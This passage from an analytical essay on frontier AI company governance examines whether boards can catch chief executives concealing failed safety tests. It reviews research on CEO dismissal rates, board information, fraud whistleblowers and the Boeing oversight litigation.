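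The split works only if the advisers keep what they hear to themselves. At OpenAI, most members of the SSC also sit on the board of the business, so a chief executive who asks that board for advice is talking to some of the people who can halt the release. The SSC can use anything these members hear, but the chief executive has a reason to tell both the board and the SSC less.

A second source of information could also make an executive more open. The model leaves this out because its chief executive loses only advice by staying silent. But an executive who expects an auditor to find a failed test would often do better to tell the directors first, because hiding it risks dismissal for dishonesty on top of any consequences of the failure itself. This seems to me the best reason to think that the two approaches can work together.

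### When employees are afraid

A second source can fail if it depends on employees who fear for their jobs. Suppose ten employees know about the failed test and each has a 10 percent chance of telling an auditor or a director. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one speaks up is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent. If fear cuts each person's chance to 2 percent, the chance that at least one speaks up falls to 18 percent. A chief executive who lets only two people know about the test can get almost the same result without frightening anybody (1 − 0.9² = 19 percent).

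Employees see what happens to the first one who talks, so they don't really decide independently whether to do the same. OpenAI's dismissal of the three safety researchers could therefore discourage many others from talking, even if the company's account of it is correct.

An auditor with the right to inspect the test logs depends less on anyone's courage, because the auditor can read the logs even if no engineer volunteers them. Fear can still affect what engineers write down. An engineer who expects trouble might log the escape as a software fault, and the auditor would then find complete records with nothing alarming in them.

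The auditors have careers to protect too. Schuett's warning about capture applies most directly if the chief executive chooses the head of the audit team, sets their pay and decides whether they keep the job. A board can make those decisions itself. It could also use an embedded assessor, an outside evaluator with continuing access to a developer's systems, staff or documents. Such an assessor has less to fear from the chief executive but may still want the contract renewed.

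A second source of information can probably still work when people are somewhat afraid to speak, provided that it draws on records as well as people and that the board controls the auditors' jobs. The board needs this source even if the chief executive trusts it, because a friendly board may hear more from an honest executive but has no protection against a dishonest one.

### Where the views part

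The skeptics, the advocates of a second source and the advocates of trust disagree on five points that evidence could help to settle:

- What triggers a dismissal. If the skeptics are right, boards seldom learn of concealment early enough for it to be the reason. Advocates of a second source think that documented concealment could be enough even while the company is doing well. Advocates of trust worry that a board which dismisses on suspicion will hear less from the next chief executive.
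- What boards learn from. Directors may depend almost entirely on management's reports, or they may get important information from auditors, employees and outsiders. Adams and Ferreira's argument matters most if the chief executive's own account is hard to replace.
- Whether action holds. Skeptics expect employees, investors and business partners to undo a dismissal. Better evidence might help a board to hold out, but only if those people care whether the chief executive was honest.
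- Whether rights and staff change what boards know. Schuett and Not For Private Gain expect them to. Skeptics suspect that management will learn to satisfy the auditors, and the friendly-board model adds the possibility that the chief executive will confide less.
- When to act. Waiting gives a board time to find out whether an executive hid something or did not know it. It also gives the executive time to prepare, and the model may already be on sale.

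## When boards dismiss chief executives, and what follows

By the usual count, boards of large American companies force out 2 to 3 percent of chief executives a year. Other methods give anything from 1 to 6 percent, and boards and departing executives both have reasons to disguise a dismissal. The low figure therefore gives only limited support to skeptics who think directors seldom learn enough to act. Most of this research also concerns poor profits rather than dishonesty, where the evidence looks quite different.

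### Counting forced dismissals

American securities rules require a listed company to report that its chief executive has left, but not why. The firm exechange, which tracks such departures, found that 31 percent of announcements since 2017 gave no reason (*CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025*, 2025). When Starbucks replaced Laxman Narasimhan in August 2024, it said he was "stepping down." In a filing the next day, the company called his exit a termination "without cause."

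Academic studies usually sort departures with rules that the economist Robert Parrino published in 1997. Jenter and Lewellen (2020), in *Performance-induced CEO turnover*, describe three steps:

1. A departure counts as forced if the press reports that the board fired the chief executive, or that they left under pressure or over policy differences.
2. If the chief executive is under 60, it also counts as forced unless the stated reason is death, poor health or another job. A retirement counts as forced if the announcement came less than six months ahead.
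3. Researchers move a case from step 2 back to voluntary if the press convincingly explains it by something unrelated to the company's activities, or if the chief executive stays on as chair.

Under these rules, a 61-year-old who retires abruptly after three terrible years left voluntarily, unless a journalist finds out otherwise.

In *Reputation, Entrenchment, and Dynamic Managerial Incentives*, Lyman found that 1,260 of 5,005 chief executive departures at North American listed companies were forced, and that about 3 percent of chief executives were dismissed each year. Lucian Taylor, a finance professor at Wharton, found a rate of 2 percent a year at the 500 largest companies from 1970 to 2006. The rate was nearly 4 percent from 2000 to 2006, according to Bloxham's *Should more CEOs be fired?* (2011).

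Jenter and Lewellen found a way to avoid sorting departures at all. They started with chief executives whose companies' shares had done best, in the top tenth. Some of these people still leave each year, because they are old or ill or want to do something else, and Jenter and Lewellen assumed that departures like these would happen whatever the results. Any higher rate among worse performers must then be due to performance. If T is the share who leave in a year at some level of performance, and O is the share who leave in the top tenth, the yearly chance of a departure caused by performance is

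(T − O) ÷ (1 − O)

In the worst-performing tenth of companies, 18.7 percent of chief executives left each year. An estimated 7.7 percent would have left for other reasons, so poor performance led to the departure of about 12 percent of those who would otherwise have stayed. Across all levels of performance, the average rate of departures caused by performance was 4.4 percent a year. A second method, which allows for a few of these departures even among the top performers, gave 6.4 percent. Under Parrino's rules for identifying forced departures, the rate in much the same data was only 2.8 percent.

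The gap comes from supposedly voluntary departures, which were twice as common after very bad results as after very good ones. The higher figures probably include some chief executives who left without pressure from the board. They also omit those dismissed over a scandal while results were good, the kind of dismissal most relevant to concealment.

The findings on founders are relevant because Altman and Dario Amodei both co-founded the companies they run. By Parrino's rules, boards forced out founders less often than other chief executives (2.5 percent a year against 3.1 percent). But using the new method, Jenter and Lewellen found that founders left because of bad performance about as often as other chief executives.

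exechange has another approach, which it calls a push-out score. As Tayan (2017), in *Retired or Fired*, explains, the score counts how many of nine warning signs a departure shows, such as short notice, faint praise in the announcement or the lack of a permanent successor. An openly announced firing scores 10. The researchers Larcker, Tayan and Watts applied it to 1,399 departures from 2017 to 2021 and found the scores spread fairly evenly across the scale, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Does CEO Turnover Data Tell Us About Succession Planning?* (2022). Hinks (2022), in *Most CEO ‘resignations’ may actually be terminations*, reports that 29 percent scored 8 or more. Scores that high went to about one in ten of those who had "retired" and to 56 percent of those who had "resigned," Board Agenda reported.

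exechange treats a score of 8 or more as a forced dismissal. By that standard boards forced out 33 percent of the 2,705 chief executives who left between 2017 and 2025, and almost 40 percent of those who left in 2025. These percentages sound far higher than the academic ones, but they are shares of departures rather than of all chief executives. exechange counted 48 forced dismissals in 2017 and a record 134 in 2024. It covers about 3,000 companies, so the yearly rate went from 1.6 percent to 4.5 percent.

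The scores are a matter of judgment, and exechange has a commercial interest in them. In *You're never too old to be fired*, Larcker and Tayan (2020) found that chief executives with less than two years in the job average about 8, while those with more than ten years still average close to 4. They conclude that boards keep watching even their longest-serving executives. That may be right, but short tenure is one of the nine warning signs, so part of the difference is built into the score.

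*How Important are Dismissals in CEO Incentives?* (Remesal, 2018) gives the lowest estimate, that boards dismiss 1.2 percent of chief executives a year for poor results. Remesal did not use news reports, but fitted a model of pay and departures to data on chief executives appointed from 1993 to 2013.

| Source | Years | Basis for the count | Share of chief executives per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remesal | Appointed 1993–2013 | Model of pay and departures | 1.2% |
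| Taylor | 1970–2006 | News reports | 2% |
| Jenter and Lewellen | 1993–2010 | News reports | 2.8% |
| Lyman | 1994–2019 | News reports | 3% |
| exechange | 2017–2024 | Push-out score of 8 or more | 1.6% to 4.5% |
| Jenter and Lewellen | 1993–2011 | All departures caused by performance | 4.4% to 6.4% |

Even by the highest estimates, fewer than one in ten chief executives lose their jobs over poor results in an average year.

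### Why boards keep chief executives they doubt

A low rate of dismissal could mean that most chief executives are good, that directors can't tell which ones are bad, or that directors know and do nothing. In *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?*, Taylor (2010) used a model to try to separate these explanations.

In the model, a board hires a chief executive without knowing how able they are. Each year it sees the company's profits relative to its industry. It also gets an "additional signal", Taylor's term for everything else directors notice, such as how the chief executive spends their time or how new projects are going. The board updates its estimate and decides whether to replace the chief executive with someone whose ability is just as uncertain. A dismissal costs the company money. It also burdens the directors personally, with effects such as the time and stress of finding a successor or the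 loss of a friend. Taylor calls this personal burden entrenchment, because it protects chief executives whom shareholders would rather see go.

A rational board would be patient even if entrenchment were zero. In a simpler version of the model that Jenter and Lewellen set out, the board's estimate of a chief executive's ability after t years is

average result so far × kt ÷ (1 + kt)

where k measures how much a single year reveals. Lyman estimates that about 40 percent of a board's initial uncertainty remains after 15 years. If that refers to the variance, k is about 0.1. Suppose profits have been 5 percentage points below the industry average for three years. The board should then blame the chief executive for about 1.2 of those points (5 × 0.3 ÷ 1.3) and put the rest down to luck.

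Taylor then found that dismissal would have to cost at least $200 million, most of it entrenchment, for a board in the model to act as rarely as real boards do. The Fiscal Times' *The Cost of Entrenchment* (2011), which draws on an interview with Taylor, gives an average of $1.3 billion, of which only $300 million was a real cost to shareholders, such as severance pay, recruitment fees and disruption. The two figures are hard to compare because the first is a minimum, but both imply that directors' private reluctance matters more than the company's expenses.

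On the larger figures, a dismissal costs shareholders $300 million, but the board acts as though it costs $1.3 billion. If the board expects its chief executive to earn the company $100 million a year less than a replacement would for eight more years, a dismissal would gain shareholders $800 million. That is more than it would cost them, but the board keeps the chief executive because the gain is less than $1.3 billion.

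The model predicts that without entrenchment, boards would dismiss 13 percent of chief executives a year and shareholder value would rise by 3 percent. Average profitability would improve by only 0.5 percent, partly because bad chief executives do damage before the board is sure about them.

Taylor infers entrenchment from the cost that remains after the model has accounted for everything else, so a mistake anywhere in the model affects the estimate. Taylor acknowledges that news reports probably miss some dismissals, and if the true rate is higher than 2 percent, the cost needed to explain it is smaller. Jenter and Lewellen also found that boards give results from three years ago about a third of the weight of last year's and mostly ignore anything older, as if a good chief executive could quickly become the wrong one. Models like Taylor's assume that boards treat ability as constant, which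 would mean giving every past year equal weight. Using a different model, Remesal put the total cost of a replacement at 3.4 percent of a company's assets, which is about half the share Taylor estimated. For the median company, Remesal's figure comes to $64 million.

Taylor also cautions that some entrenchment may be worth having, because a company might need to offer job security to attract a talented chief executive. In the larger half of the S&P 500, an index of big listed companies, entrenchment was close to zero. Taylor suggests this is because directors of very large companies have a higher public profile and care more about their reputations. Directors of frontier developers are at least as visible, so personal reluctance to dismiss may be a smaller problem for them than the main estimate suggests. But Taylor assumes in the model that the board gets its information honestly.

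### Independent of whom?

Lyman's estimates suggest that adding independent directors, as reformers often propose, does little to make dismissal easier. The effective cost of replacing a chief executive was about 15 percent higher for boards with few independent directors than for boards with many. Remesal found a gap of only 4 percent at big companies, and at small companies the more independent boards faced higher costs. One possible reason is that independent directors still have to find time to run a search and still depend on the chief executive for information.

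In *Governance and CEO Turnover*, Fisman, Khurana and colleagues (2014) argue that it matters whom a board is independent of. In their model, directors face one penalty for going against the chief executive and another for going against shareholders. Profit in the model is the sum of the chief executive's quality, the company's characteristics and luck. The board can tell these apart, but shareholders may mistake bad luck for bad management.

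Suppose a chief executive adds 1 to profit and bad luck takes away 3. Shareholders see a loss of 2 and want the chief executive dismissed. The board knows the chief executive is better than average, but if defying shareholders would harm the board enough, it will dismiss the chief executive anyway. A board protected from shareholders can hold off on the dismissal.

Fisman and colleagues tested this on dismissals at large American companies from 1994 to 2007, measuring protection by the number of rules a company had against takeovers. Companies with more protection had better results before a dismissal than those with less, and the chief executives they kept also did better. If protection merely sheltered bad chief executives, both differences would have gone the other way. The benefit of protection was greatest where boards had many independent directors or the chief executive was new, which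 is where shareholders could most easily have forced a dismissal. Fisman and colleagues don't claim that protection is good for companies overall, and they cite several studies that found it harmful.

Other evidence supports the premise that boards punish bad luck. Jenter and Kanaan, in *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation*, studied 875 dismissals from 1993 to 2009 and found that boards were more likely to fire a chief executive when the whole industry did badly. In an earlier version with fewer cases, they estimated that a fall in industry performance from the 75th to the 25th percentile raised the chance of dismissal by about half.

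The Long-Term Benefit Trust and the OpenAI Foundation are meant, roughly, to protect boards from shareholders. On this evidence, that protection could help a board keep a chief executive whose caution had hurt sales. It does much less to help a board remove a dishonest one, because it doesn't reduce what directors risk by opposing the chief executive.

Dismissing a chief executive can also harm a director's own career. *Sacking a CEO can harm a board director's career* (Board Agenda, 2025) reports research concluding that, depending on the timing and circumstances, outsiders may see a forced dismissal as a sign that the board had failed to monitor the chief executive. The reputational pressure that makes directors of big companies act could therefore also make them hesitate, especially if the problem had gone on for years under their supervision. Bloxham writes that after HP's board removed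 Mark Hurd over ethics violations, the new chief executive and a new chair asked for volunteers among the directors to resign so that the two of them could rebuild the board with people they knew.

### When the problem is dishonesty

Few chief executives visibly lose their jobs over misconduct of any kind. exechange found 44 such cases among the 2,705 departures it studied, or about five a year at 3,000 companies. It has no category for misleading the board. Of the 44 cases, 13 together involved affairs with employees or disrespectful behavior, 14 involved unspecified violations of company standards, and four involved a breach of fiduciary duty, the obligation to act in the company's interests.

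Some boards have probably dismissed chief executives for dishonesty but given another reason. Contracts usually list dishonesty among the grounds for dismissal "for cause," but exechange notes that proving cause is difficult and invites a lawsuit. A board that has caught its chief executive lying can avoid a legal dispute by accepting a resignation.

People rarely keep their jobs once a regulator has identified them as responsible for false financial reporting. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The consequences to managers for financial misrepresentation*, followed all 2,206 people whom American authorities held responsible in 788 enforcement actions between 1978 and 2006. By the end of the enforcement period, 93 percent had lost their jobs, and most of them had been explicitly fired. Dismissal was more likely when the misconduct had cost shareholders more and when the company was better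 governed.

The 93 percent figure may be lower today. CPA Practice Advisor, describing a study of 237 misconduct cases from 2003 to 2015, says that changes in enforcement during those years eased the consequences. The figure also includes everyone who had gone by the end of a process that typically takes almost five years, so it doesn't show that boards acted quickly or acted first.

Jenter and Lewellen found much less severe consequences. They studied 412 chief executives who were in office when a period of misconduct ended, before it came to light. The misconduct included accounting irregularities, alleged securities fraud and stock options falsely dated to an earlier day when the shares were cheaper. Over the next five years, 21 percent of them left each year, compared with 12 percent in other years. Of the 412, 231 left, and about half of those departures count as forced under Parrino's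 rules. Boards therefore visibly forced out a little over a quarter of the original group.

The results most likely differ because everyone in the first study had been named as a culprit, whereas the second covered people who had only been in charge, some of whom may have known nothing. *The importance of distinguishing errors from irregularities in restatement research* (Hennes, Leone and Miller, 2008) draws the same distinction for restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. It separates honest mistakes from deliberate misstatements. Jenter and Lewellen cite it among several studies that found more turnover of chief executives after restatements, especially those correcting deliberate misstatements. Figures that combine both kinds of restatement show a smaller effect than figures for deliberate misstatements alone. *Restatements and their ripple effects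 insights* (Pupecki, 2024) reports that 22 percent of companies that restated their accounts in 2023 changed chief executive that year, compared with 15 percent of the rest.

Boards, or the people who pressure them, seem to treat a chief executive's dishonesty as worse than ignorance once they have evidence to tell the two apart. This is a reason for a safety board to collect such evidence early.

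Good results can protect a chief executive even after misconduct comes to light. In Jenter and Lewellen's model, misconduct raised the yearly chance of a performance-related departure from 6.2 percent to 16.5 percent. It had no significant effect on other departures, so chief executives with excellent results were no more likely to leave than usual. Jenter and Lewellen conclude that boards seem willing to forgive misconduct if performance is good enough. Probably few top performers had a scandal, so the study could have missed a modest effect. But Biggerstaff, Cicero and Puckett found a similar pattern among chief executives with suspicious option grants, who appeared to escape discipline while investors were optimistic and were more likely to lose their jobs when the stock market fell.

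This suggests that documented concealment may not be enough for a board to dismiss a chief executive while the company is doing well. Directors may more easily forgive a chief executive for hiding a safety test at a frontier developer whose revenue is growing fast than at a struggling one.

All of these studies share a more basic limit, which is that they contain only misconduct that somebody discovered. The chance that an executive who conceals something will lose their job is

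P(discovery) × P(dismissal after discovery)

and the studies estimate only the second part. If 93 percent of those who are found out lose their jobs, but only one in five is ever found out, then 81 percent of dishonest executives keep them. The records of discovered cases are imperfect as well. Karpoff, Koester and colleagues (2014), in *Database Challenges in Financial Misconduct Research*, checked four widely used databases against 1,099 enforcement cases to look for biases in them.

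The missing cases include successes by boards as well as frauds that nobody caught. Some directors will have found a problem early, dismissed the chief executive quietly and corrected the accounts before a regulator got involved.

### After a dismissal

Companies often do better after they replace a chief executive, but this is weak evidence that the board chose well. Huson, Malatesta and Parrino found in 2004 that profitability improved more after a change at companies with more outside directors and more institutional shareholders, such as pension funds. According to Fisman and colleagues, the three researchers took this as a sign that such companies make better decisions about whom to fire.

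Fisman and colleagues argue that better results after a dismissal don't show whether protection from shareholders helps the board or merely shelters a bad chief executive, because in their model results improve in both cases. If anything, they say, a board that finds dismissal hard should see the largest improvement, because it waits until the chief executive is terrible. Luck can also explain the improvement. A board that fires an average chief executive after an unlucky year will probably see better results the next year, and it would have seen them anyway. To show that the dismissal helped, a study has to compare the company with others that did equally badly and kept their chief executives.

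The evidence from share prices is also mixed. According to Remesal's summary, Huson and colleagues found that shares tend to rise when a company announces a replacement. Larcker, Tayan and Watts found large losses around departures with high push-out scores. In Tayan's examples, shares in Weatherford, an oilfield services company close to bankruptcy, rose 32 percent in a day when its chief executive left, while Ralph Lauren's fell 12 percent. A fall may mean that investors wanted to keep the chief executive, or that they learned of problems from the departure. A board that removes someone for concealment should probably expect a fall for the second reason, which would not prove that the dismissal was wrong.

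Boards are often unprepared for departures they have caused. In the data that Larcker, Tayan and Watts used, most companies that named an interim chief executive had apparently pushed out the previous one. After a voluntary departure, 89 percent of permanent successors came from inside the company, compared with 41 percent after a departure with a high score. Shares of companies that turned to one of their own directors did worse over the following six months than shares of companies that chose someone else, though the companies that turned to a director may have been in more trouble to begin with.

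Celentano and Mello (2024), in *Why Do Firms Often Not Have a CEO Succession Plan?*, tested whether preparation helps. They searched American companies' annual filings from 1998 to 2018 for mentions of a succession plan and found one in place about a third of the time. Around a forced dismissal, profitability fell far less at companies with a plan, and in the year of the change it fell least if the successor came from inside. Celentano and Mello say these patterns don't prove that the plans caused the difference. Companies with a plan were more than twice as large as the others, for example, and may have had better boards in ways nobody measured.

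Celentano and Mello then estimated a model in which a succession plan makes the board's assessment of inside candidates about 25 percent more accurate and, if an insider takes over, cuts the cost of the change by up to a third. In the model, requiring every company to have a plan would raise shareholder value by about 3 percent. Yet boards behaved as though adopting one would cost 4 percent of the company's assets. The researchers found no sign that plans hurt profits, so they attribute the reluctance to burdens on directors themselves, including the work involved and the risk that the chief executive will take the plan as a lack of confidence and retaliate.

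The last point suggests that a safety board should insist on a succession plan while relations are good, because starting one after suspicions arise would warn the chief executive. When the problem is concealment, the obvious inside candidate may have helped to hide the information, or may be loyal enough to the old chief executive to refuse the job. The board would therefore benefit from having a second candidate whom the chief executive did not recommend.

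There is little research on chief executives who return soon after a dismissal, as Altman did within days in 2023, and none of the studies above follows such cases. Most of them identify a change by comparing the chief executive's name from one year to the next, so a board that dismissed its chief executive in March and gave in by April could look like one that had done nothing. The data on what follows a dismissal therefore come mostly from dismissals that lasted, and they can't show how often employees or investors manage to reverse one.

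### When bad results may arrive only once

Boards learn slowly about a chief executive's ability even though profits arrive every quarter. Serious accidents are much rarer, so a clean record reveals very little. Suppose that a careless chief executive has a 2 percent chance of a serious accident each year and a careful one has a 0.5 percent chance. A board that starts out thinking the two equally likely, and then sees three years without an accident, should put the probability that its chief executive is careless at

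0.98³ ÷ (0.98³ + 0.995³) ≈ 0.49

After three good years, the board has learned almost nothing about whether the chief executive is careless. A single accident in the first year would have raised the probability of carelessness to 80 percent (0.02 ÷ 0.025), but by then the harm would be done. A board that waits for bad outcomes, as boards mostly seem to do with profits, could keep a careless chief executive for decades or until the first disaster.

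A board's incentives also differ when an executive conceals a safety problem. Taylor measures a good dismissal by what it does for shareholders, and Karpoff and colleagues found that dismissal is more likely when misconduct has cost shareholders more. A hidden safety problem may cost them nothing for years, and concealing it might even help them by getting a product out sooner. The board would then lack the financial pressure that leads boards to act on poor profits or false accounts, or would be under pressure not to act. A safety board has a mandate to care about harm to other people, but it would have to act without the falling share price that usually wins investors' support.

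The findings on honesty carry over better, because an executive can deceive a board about a test long before anyone gets hurt. Boards can also check for deception much more often than they can observe an accident. Suppose each model launch produces one failed test, and a dishonest chief executive has an independent 50 percent chance of leaving each failure out of the report to the safety committee. If the committee has someone compare each report with the full test log, the chance of catching at least one omission over four launches is 94 percent (1 − 0.5⁴). The comparison would also catch omissions that were honest mistakes.

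## What directors rely on, and who uncovers concealment

A director can catch an omission by comparing management's report with the full test log, but only if they think to ask for the log. Researchers have used confidential files on private equity investments and minutes of board meetings to study what directors know and how often they ask for information. Other researchers have studied who first exposed large corporate frauds and found that it was usually someone other than the board.

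### Opinions count for more than figures

Outsiders seldom learn what a board knew when it dismissed a chief executive. *Monitoring Managers* (Cornelli, Kominek and Ljungqvist, 2012) overcomes this problem by using the files of the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, which invests in formerly communist countries. The bank had invested in 43 private equity funds, which bought stakes in 473 companies across 19 countries and had seats on their boards. Twice a year, bank staff wrote a confidential report on each company, recording its performance against budget (hard information) and what directors privately thought of the chief executive (soft information).

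When directors considered a chief executive incompetent, the chance of a forced dismissal the following year rose by 30.6 percentage points. The usual rate was 6.8 percent. A one-step fall on a five-point performance scale, such as from meeting the budget to missing it, added only 8.5 points. The directors considered more than the company's results, since 46 percent of their first complaints about competence followed a year in which the company had met or beaten its targets. They also kept chief executives whose bad results they blamed on luck or an honest mistake.

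So some boards do notice problems before they appear in the results. But these directors represented funds that owned a third of the company on average and typically stayed for five or six years. Watching companies was the fund managers' job. A volunteer on a safety board has less time and no money at stake.

The study also contains much more evidence about competence than about honesty. Directors complained of self-dealing at only seven companies, in one case because managers had produced false invoices to inflate the results. Two of the seven chief executives were fired, one bankrupted the company and one was eventually cleared. The other three owned most of the shares, so nobody could remove them. Seven cases prove little, but the chief executives of Meta and SpaceX are protected in the same way because they hold most of the votes.

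Soft information played a larger part in dismissals once boards had the legal power to remove the chief executive. At first, only a shareholders' meeting could do this in these countries. Thirteen of them later gave boards that power, and the dismissal rate rose from about 3 percent a year to 13 percent in the year of the change, then settled at around 9. A bad opinion of the chief executive raised the chance of dismissal by 22.5 percentage points before the change and by nearly 49 afterward. The effect of missing the budget hardly changed. Cornelli and colleagues suggest that a director can prove a missed target to shareholders but can't easily pass on an impression.

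Overseers who must persuade others therefore need more hard information than those who can act alone. Anthropic's trustees, for example, can replace directors but cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves. If they came to distrust him, they would have to convince the board with evidence or change the board first.

The legal changes also helped show whether firing the chief executive does any good, which most research on dismissals leaves open. A simple comparison showed no improvement afterward, because boards intervene at companies already in trouble. Cornelli and colleagues used the new laws to isolate the effect of the dismissal itself and found that it nearly doubled the chance of a successful sale or stock market listing.

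### What the minutes record

*What do boards really do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2013) examined a year of minutes from each of eleven Israeli companies in which the state held a large stake, covering 402 board and committee meetings and 2,459 issues. Management gave the board a single option on 99 percent of the issues. The boards disagreed with the chief executive 2.5 percent of the time and asked for more information on 8 percent of issues, or roughly once every two meetings.

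The chief executive attended virtually all of these board meetings, according to Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach's 2011 working paper. An employee who wanted to contradict the chief executive there would have had to do it to their face. One chief executive chose a major business partner and simply informed the board, which later voted only on the legal papers. Another board wanted to cut the budget but approved the chief executive's proposal after he said a cut would verge on a vote of no confidence.

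All of this fits the skeptics' view, but a low rate of disagreement can also mean that chief executives drop proposals they expect to lose. In 63 percent of meetings, the board did at least one thing that a rubber-stamp board would not, such as asking for more information or changing a proposal. Minutes also leave out whatever directors learn over lunch or by telephone. The sample is small, and it is unusual because government ministers appointed the directors, who earned between $185 and $350 per meeting.

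One episode looks much like concealment. A chief executive was good at launching projects but bad at running the company day to day. The board received regular figures on operations until they became bad enough that he stopped reporting them. After many months the directors agreed that he was the wrong person for the job, and some told him so. He found another post, and the company publicly thanked him for his contribution.

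A regular report makes silence more informative. When a figure is due every quarter, its absence needs explaining, unlike silence about a test that nobody expected to hear about. Suppose an executive with nothing to hide misses a report 5 percent of the time, and one with something to hide misses it half the time. A director who began by thinking concealment 5 percent likely should raise that to about 34 percent after one missed report:

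(0.05 × 0.5) ÷ (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 0.34

That easily justifies a phone call but not a dismissal, and the Israeli board took many months even though it could see the gap.

### When independent directors help

It is hard to tell whether independent directors improve a company, because a company may appoint them when it is already in difficulty. *When are outside directors effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) therefore uses a change in the rules to study their effect. After the Enron and WorldCom scandals, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required audit committees to consist entirely of independent directors, and stock exchanges began to require an independent majority on the board. Some companies already complied, while others had to add outsiders.

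Performance improved after outsiders joined the board if information about the company was easy to get, and worsened if it was hard to get. The researchers measured this difficulty by how many stock analysts followed the company, how wrong their forecasts were and how much they disagreed.

A 2007 draft by Duchin and colleagues gives effect sizes, which may differ from those they published. Raising the share of outsiders by ten percentage points, or about one seat on a typical board, increased the return on assets by 2.9 points at the companies that were easiest to understand and reduced it by 3.9 points at the hardest. The average return was around 15 percent, so these are very large effects for one seat. The estimated effects on share prices are larger still, with five-year returns 88 percent higher in the first group and 69 percent lower in the second. The direction of these effects is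 more believable than their size. The years studied, 2000 to 2005, included the dot-com crash, which may have hurt hard-to-forecast companies for reasons unrelated to their boards.

The study measured profits and share prices, so it can't show whether directors caught anyone hiding anything. It does suggest that independence is a poor substitute for information. A frontier developer is probably among the hardest companies for outsiders to learn about, since even specialists disagree about what its safety tests mean. Adding independent directors without giving them a way to learn about the company might achieve nothing, or do harm. Advocates of a second source and advocates of trust can both cite this finding, because both propose ways to make directors better informed.

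Companies also partly choose how hard it is for directors to get information. *Do Independent Directors Cause Improvements in Firm Transparency?* used a similar rule change and found that the gap between what insiders and outsiders knew changed at companies that had to add independent directors. It concludes that companies can adjust how open they are. A safety board might therefore get better information by insisting on it, if management has reason to cooperate.

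### Who exposes fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds that came to light between 1996 and 2004 at American companies with more than $750 million in assets. They started from shareholder lawsuits, removed those that looked frivolous, and read about 800 news articles per case to work out who had set off the scandal. They credit the Texas edition of *The Wall Street Journal* with setting off the Enron scandal. Sherron Watkins, the employee usually called the Enron whistleblower, came forward when the story was already emerging.

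None of the cases reached a verdict, so they remain allegations, and some may have been gross negligence or mistakes.

The companies' own governance, which includes the board and management, brought about three in ten of the cases to light. Most of those coincided with a change of management or a financial crisis. This suggests that new executives often found what their predecessors had left behind, and that directors less often caught an executive who was still in charge. In about 95 percent of the other 152 cases, the first move came from one of these groups:

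| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 14.5% |
| Stock analysts | About 14% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 7% |
| Shareholders' lawyers | 3% |
| Shareholders | 3% |

Employees' share may be an underestimate, because an employee could have secretly tipped off a journalist or analyst who seemed to make the discovery. When the researchers gave more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements, journalists' share rose to 24 percent.

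These numbers leave out frauds that directors stopped early, so they understate what boards do. Dyck and colleagues therefore draw no conclusion about how well internal controls work, but they can show who steps in after those controls have failed.

Access to inside information made a group about 15 percentage points more likely to expose a fraud, though this advantage disappeared in the largest cases. Employees and auditors were the only groups that mostly relied on such access, and both suffered professionally for speaking up. Among employees who gave their names, 82 percent said they had been fired, had quit under duress or had seen their duties significantly changed. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, whereas about 15 percent lost the client when somebody else exposed a fraud they had missed.

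Incentives and duties seem to affect who uncovers fraud. Under American law, whistleblowers receive 15 to 30 percent of what the government recovers from a company that defrauded it. In healthcare, where the government is a major customer, employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Auditors' share rose from 6 to 24 percent after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, when a new standard gave them more responsibility for detecting fraud. The collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, may also have frightened them. Sarbanes-Oxley's legal protection for employees had no visible effect.

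On the whole, this evidence supports the advocates of a second source. People with inside access do uncover concealment, and they uncover more when it is their job or they have something to gain. The evidence also supports the skeptics' suspicion that a board is rarely the first to know. However, several groups in the table would be little help with AI safety. Analysts and short sellers, for example, look for overstated profits, and a hidden test result may not show up in the accounts.

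### How much stays hidden

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the fall of Arthur Andersen to estimate how many frauds go undetected. Andersen's former clients had to find new auditors and came under much closer scrutiny, which exposed old frauds. If those clients were no more dishonest than other companies, the extra frauds found among them indicate how many go undetected elsewhere.

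By one estimate, only a third of frauds are detected in normal times, and about 10 percent of large listed companies are committing securities fraud in any given year. The true share detected could be lower, because even close scrutiny misses some frauds. It could be higher if Andersen's clients were more prone to fraud than average, which is possible because there were signs before the Enron scandal that its audits had worsened.

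If a third of dishonest executives are discovered, and 93 percent of those lose their jobs, as in the enforcement cases that Karpoff and colleagues studied, then

0.33 × 0.93 ≈ 0.31

and more than two-thirds keep their positions. The two studies define misconduct differently, so this is a rough figure. It still suggests that discovery is a bigger obstacle than the willingness to act afterward, at least for false accounting.

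### Boeing and the duty to have a reporting system

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Shareholders sued Boeing's directors in Delaware for failing in their duty of oversight, often called the Caremark duty after a 1996 case.

Directors' duty of oversight is narrow. Delaware's Supreme Court held in 2006 that directors breach it if they utterly fail to set up any system for reporting to the board, or if they have one and consciously ignore its reports. Shareholders must show bad faith, not just carelessness. The judge in the Caremark case called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff. Courts dismiss most such claims before hearing evidence, and those that survive usually settle.

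An exception came in 2019, in a case about Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The Delaware Supreme Court let the claim go ahead because the board allegedly had no committee for food safety and no regular process for discussing it, even though food safety was about the most important risk an ice cream company could face.

The Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing in September 2021. According to the shareholders' complaint, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, the board did not discuss it regularly, and no rule required management to report on it. The directors did not hold a call about the first crash until more than three weeks after it happened, and attendance was optional. The shareholders had obtained internal board papers before suing. Where these recorded no discussion of safety, the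 judge was willing to infer that there had been none.

These were allegations, which a court must accept as true when deciding whether a case can proceed. The directors settled for $237.5 million, paid by insurers, so there was no trial and no finding that they had breached their duty.

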